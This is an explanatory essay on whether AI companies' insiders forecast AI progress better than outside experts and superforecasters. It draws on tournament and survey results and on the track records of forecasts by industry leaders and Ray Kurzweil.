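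Private data can also mislead the people who have it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over that period OpenAI improved its models mainly through later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. In 2025 an OpenAI employee who looked only at pretraining loss might have thought that progress had nearly stopped, even though any ChatGPT subscriber could see the models improving.

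### Why the advantage is mostly about the next year

A forecast about next spring's models can partly describe models that already exist. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three or four months, and firms need more time to test and release the models. An insider may therefore know a good deal about the following six months or year. The abilities of models in 2035 depend on methods that nobody has tried yet, so an insider's private results are much less useful for predicting them.

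Such results are even weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals or courts will change, and Sam Altman has admitted that OpenAI misjudged AI's social and economic effects. Outsiders also find these effects harder to predict. A survey described below found that forecasts for 2025 were more accurate about test scores than about AI's effects in the world. So if insiders' private information helps, it mostly helps with questions that are already easier to forecast.

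### The tournament of 2022

The best-documented outside forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters, people whose short-range forecasts had proved unusually accurate. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, and whether good short-range forecasters had distinctive views about the long term. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

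Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
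| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about 0.2% on the experts' figures and 0.003% on the superforecasters', a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view. But the same few advances in language models raised all four scores, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four.

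Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and green technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Their higher AI figures therefore don't show that they understood technology better in general. On green technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

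Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

The tournament compared superforecasters with experts, not with AI firms, so it can't show that the firms would have done better. It does show that forecasters with a good record on other short-range questions can still be badly wrong about AI. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero.

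### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters came much closer in a survey run by the AI Digest, which asked 421 people to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
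| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Forecasters who knew this had to predict a smaller increase.

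They did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. The starting figure they were given was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. They also overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the true figure was about 0.6%.

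These forecasters were not typical. Most had heard about the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their results are weak evidence that people who expect AGI soon are better forecasters than the sceptical superforecasters of 2022, because the survey's forecasters had to look only one year ahead instead of three and had already seen ChatGPT. Within the survey, people who expected such machines after 2030 were very slightly more accurate than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could easily be chance.

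### What a larger panel of experts expects

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has asked a fixed group of people for new forecasts every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The median expert expected slower change than the heads of AI firms did. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". In August Demis Hassabis put AGI perhaps five to ten years away. The panel's median expert still expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by the existing trend.

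The forecasts of the panel's industry members looked much like those of the other experts. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on each relevant question, making 408 comparisons, and found statistically significant differences in 32. Chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the idea that working in the industry gives people a distinctive view of the future, whether through knowledge or wishful thinking. However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and fewer still would have seen unreleased models. If those people's forecasts did differ from everyone else's, averaging them with the rest of the industry group could easily hide the difference.

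In LEAP, the institute asked a panel of experts to predict what share of panelists would say in 2030 that "rapid" progress, in which AI does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer, best matched reality. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves about half for the moderate scenario. People have often misread this result, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A panelist who was almost certain that the panel would split this way would also be almost certain that the moderate scenario would win, and so would give rapid progress hardly any chance. The institute corrected its wording in November 2025 after readers pointed out the mistake.

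### A prize problem fourteen years early

LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more, and the least optimistic quarter put it at 30% or less.

It happened within about a year. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof came in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it by working with Claude, Anthropic's model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent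 mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so Claude's contribution counts as substantial help.

Experts gave the event a 60% chance of happening by 2040. They were right that it would probably happen but very wrong about when. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% over 15 years would mean only about 6% in the first year. Most experts probably expected the chance to start lower and grow as AI improved, in which case they would have given the first year less than 6%.

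LEAP's forecasters have underestimated AI progress on other short-range questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five problems, as the test had only 15 at the time. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them.

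In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Inside knowledge should help most on this sort of question, since at least a few people at Anthropic presumably knew roughly how good Mythos was when the survey began.

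By then the panel had begun to move towards the firms' view. Its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average had risen since 2025 from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Even so, the median forecast for AGI was 2050, much later than most heads of AI firms suggest. Part of the gap comes from LEAP's definition. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks that matter, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A system that could prove great theorems but couldn't reliably do an accountant's job would not count. Most panel members also have to agree that AGI exists.

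The median forecast of 2050 also makes the panel sound more confident than it was. Experts gave that year assuming AGI would arrive before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both views would think AGI only 40% likely by 2050.

### How have the firms' own forecasts done?

Nobody has scored AI firms' forecasts as systematically as the institute scored its tournament. The firms' leaders make many predictions in interviews and essays, and the public mostly remembers the striking ones. The five below are among the best known and all came with dates, so they are not a random sample.

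In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code. That autumn he said that 90% was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. If he meant the world's software, the forecast failed, since no measurement of the wider industry came near 90% by September 2025. It was roughly right if he meant Anthropic's code, but that judgment rests on his own report.

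The claim is also less dramatic than it sounds. Anthropic later reported that Mythos had led its engineers to add eight times as many lines of code as before. If they still wrote the same number of lines by hand, AI would account for 88% of the total without replacing any of their own coding. In self-reports, Anthropic's staff estimated that the model made them only about four times as productive.

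**Anthropic on "powerful AI".** The same month, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. The deadline is still a few months away. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but there is a strong case that a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis meets that part of the forecast, and Anthropic was far closer than LEAP's median expert. The other disciplines will be harder to judge than mathematics, where a proof can be checked. There is no agreed test for whether an AI system is as good a biologist as a Nobel laureate, or agreement on how many disciplines count as "most".

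**OpenAI's research intern.** In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that it might fail. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. Two months later it reported that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% without help. A human intern with that record could still be useful, so the claim is reasonable. But OpenAI set the goal, decided what counted as an intern and graded the result. The goal was also as much a plan as a forecast, because OpenAI could put more people and computers on the project if it fell behind.

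In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In December 2024 he called this "increasingly likely". The prediction was wrong. Even in April 2026, the best model on METR's test could complete software tasks with 80% reliability only if they would take a human expert no more than about an hour and a half, and many programmers can reliably complete longer tasks. Musk has since moved the date to the end of 2026. His robotaxi forecasts were also too early.

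**Aschenbrenner's essay.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", by which he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. That date has not passed, and "strikingly plausible" could mean 30% or 70%, so it will be hard to mark him wrong whatever happens. His more definite claims had mixed results:

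- He predicted an enormous rise in spending on data centres, and firms have spent even more than he expected.
- He expected AI revenue to reach a rate of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March 2026 the most generous estimate was about $60 billion.
- He expected freely downloadable models to fade as firms kept their methods secret. In mid-2026 the best Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind.

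Missing the revenue figure by less than half is respectable for a two-year forecast, particularly since the forecasters in the AI Digest survey were too low by nearly half after one year. The claim about downloadable models was a worse mistake, because much of his argument for treating AI as a national secret depended on it. The very best models are still secret, which a defender could point out, but that isn't what most readers would have understood by "fade".

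### Kurzweil's score

Ray Kurzweil has a longer record than any of these people, and he too graded it himself. In January 2010 he reviewed 108 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He rated 89 as entirely correct, 13 as essentially correct (meaning they would come true within a few years), 3 as partially correct, 2 as about ten years off and 1 as wrong. If we count the first two groups as successes, he was right 94% of the time.

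The science journalist John Rennie attacked this score in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in 2010, two years before Google hired Kurzweil. Rennie accepted that Kurzweil was a brilliant inventor with a good sense of trends, but argued that many of his predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. For example, Kurzweil was right that computers would come in many shapes and sizes, but wrong that they would commonly be embedded in rings, earrings and other jewellery.

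Kurzweil defended several doubtful predictions by interpreting them generously. He had predicted that three-dimensional computer chips would be common by 2009, and later said that many if not most chips were now three-dimensional. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey in which they were expected to reach only about a quarter of the memory market, and 6% of the rest, by 2015. Kurzweil had also predicted glasses that projected images into the wearer's eyes. Some existed, and he pointed out that he had never said they would be common.

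Rennie thought even Kurzweil's clear successes deserved less credit than they got. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that people would use portable computers to reach international networks of libraries and information services. But since the 1980s the French had been using Minitel, a network of home terminals, to look up phone numbers and buy train tickets. A forecast that existing services will spread is useful, but it is weak evidence that the forecaster can foresee something that doesn't exist yet.

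Independent graders judged Kurzweil's later predictions much more harshly. In 2020 the researcher Stuart Armstrong reported that volunteers had judged more than half of the predictions for 2019 to be false. Rennie's objection applies here too, because whether a vague prediction is marked true or false can depend on how strictly the grader reads it.

Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will be able to pass as human by 2029 is easier to check than most, because he has bet Mitchell Kapor, a computing pioneer, $20,000 on it. In 2010 Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered this highly unrealistic. It looks much more realistic now, and Kurzweil deserves credit for having kept to the date for decades. But he expected researchers to get there by reverse-engineering the human brain, whereas the firms that have come closest trained networks on text.

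### Knowledge or optimism?

Amodei and Anthropic predicted what AI would be able to do by 2026 more accurately than most outsiders did. They may have known something outsiders didn't, or they may have been optimists at a time when AI happened to progress quickly.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and that the change came in April 2024. Epoch AI also reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering.

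Correct forecasts during a fast period can't show whether a forecaster has inside knowledge or always predicts fast progress. For example, one forecaster might have inside knowledge and correctly predict 80% of fast years and 80% of slow ones, while another knows nothing and predicts a fast year every time. If one of them correctly predicts a fast year, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 to 1, which slightly favours the explanation that the forecaster knows nothing. A correct prediction of a slow year would identify the forecaster with inside knowledge, since the other never predicts one.

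The direction of forecasters' errors is more informative. A well-informed, unbiased forecaster should be too early about as often as too late. Musk was too early, Amodei was too early about code unless he meant only firms like his own, and Aschenbrenner was too early about revenue. LEAP's experts and the superforecasters of 2022 were mostly too late about AI. This suggests that the firms' leaders tend to be too optimistic, as we would expect from their incentives, and that outsiders have been too pessimistic.

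Insiders don't always predict fast progress, though. In December 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that progress would get harder in 2025 because the low-hanging fruit was gone, although he still expected a good deal of it. He had access to as much private information as almost anyone, but Epoch's index kept rising at its new, faster rate.

The case that AI firms know more than outsiders is strongest for short-term, specific forecasts. OpenAI named a month for its research intern almost a year ahead, and the people who chose that month knew what the company's models could already do and what it planned to try next. The case is weakest for claims such as Hassabis's that AGI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, since he could not have learned that from any training result.

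LEAP may eventually provide a fairer test. It will run until 2028, and its panelists from the leading firms answer the same questions over the same few weeks as economists and superforecasters, and can't grade their own forecasts. If these insiders forecast next year's models more accurately but do no better on employment or medicine, the likelier explanation will be that they know more. If they give higher numbers for everything, including developments that turn out to be slow, the likelier explanation will be optimism. There are only about 20 of them, so it may take many questions to tell which explanation is right.
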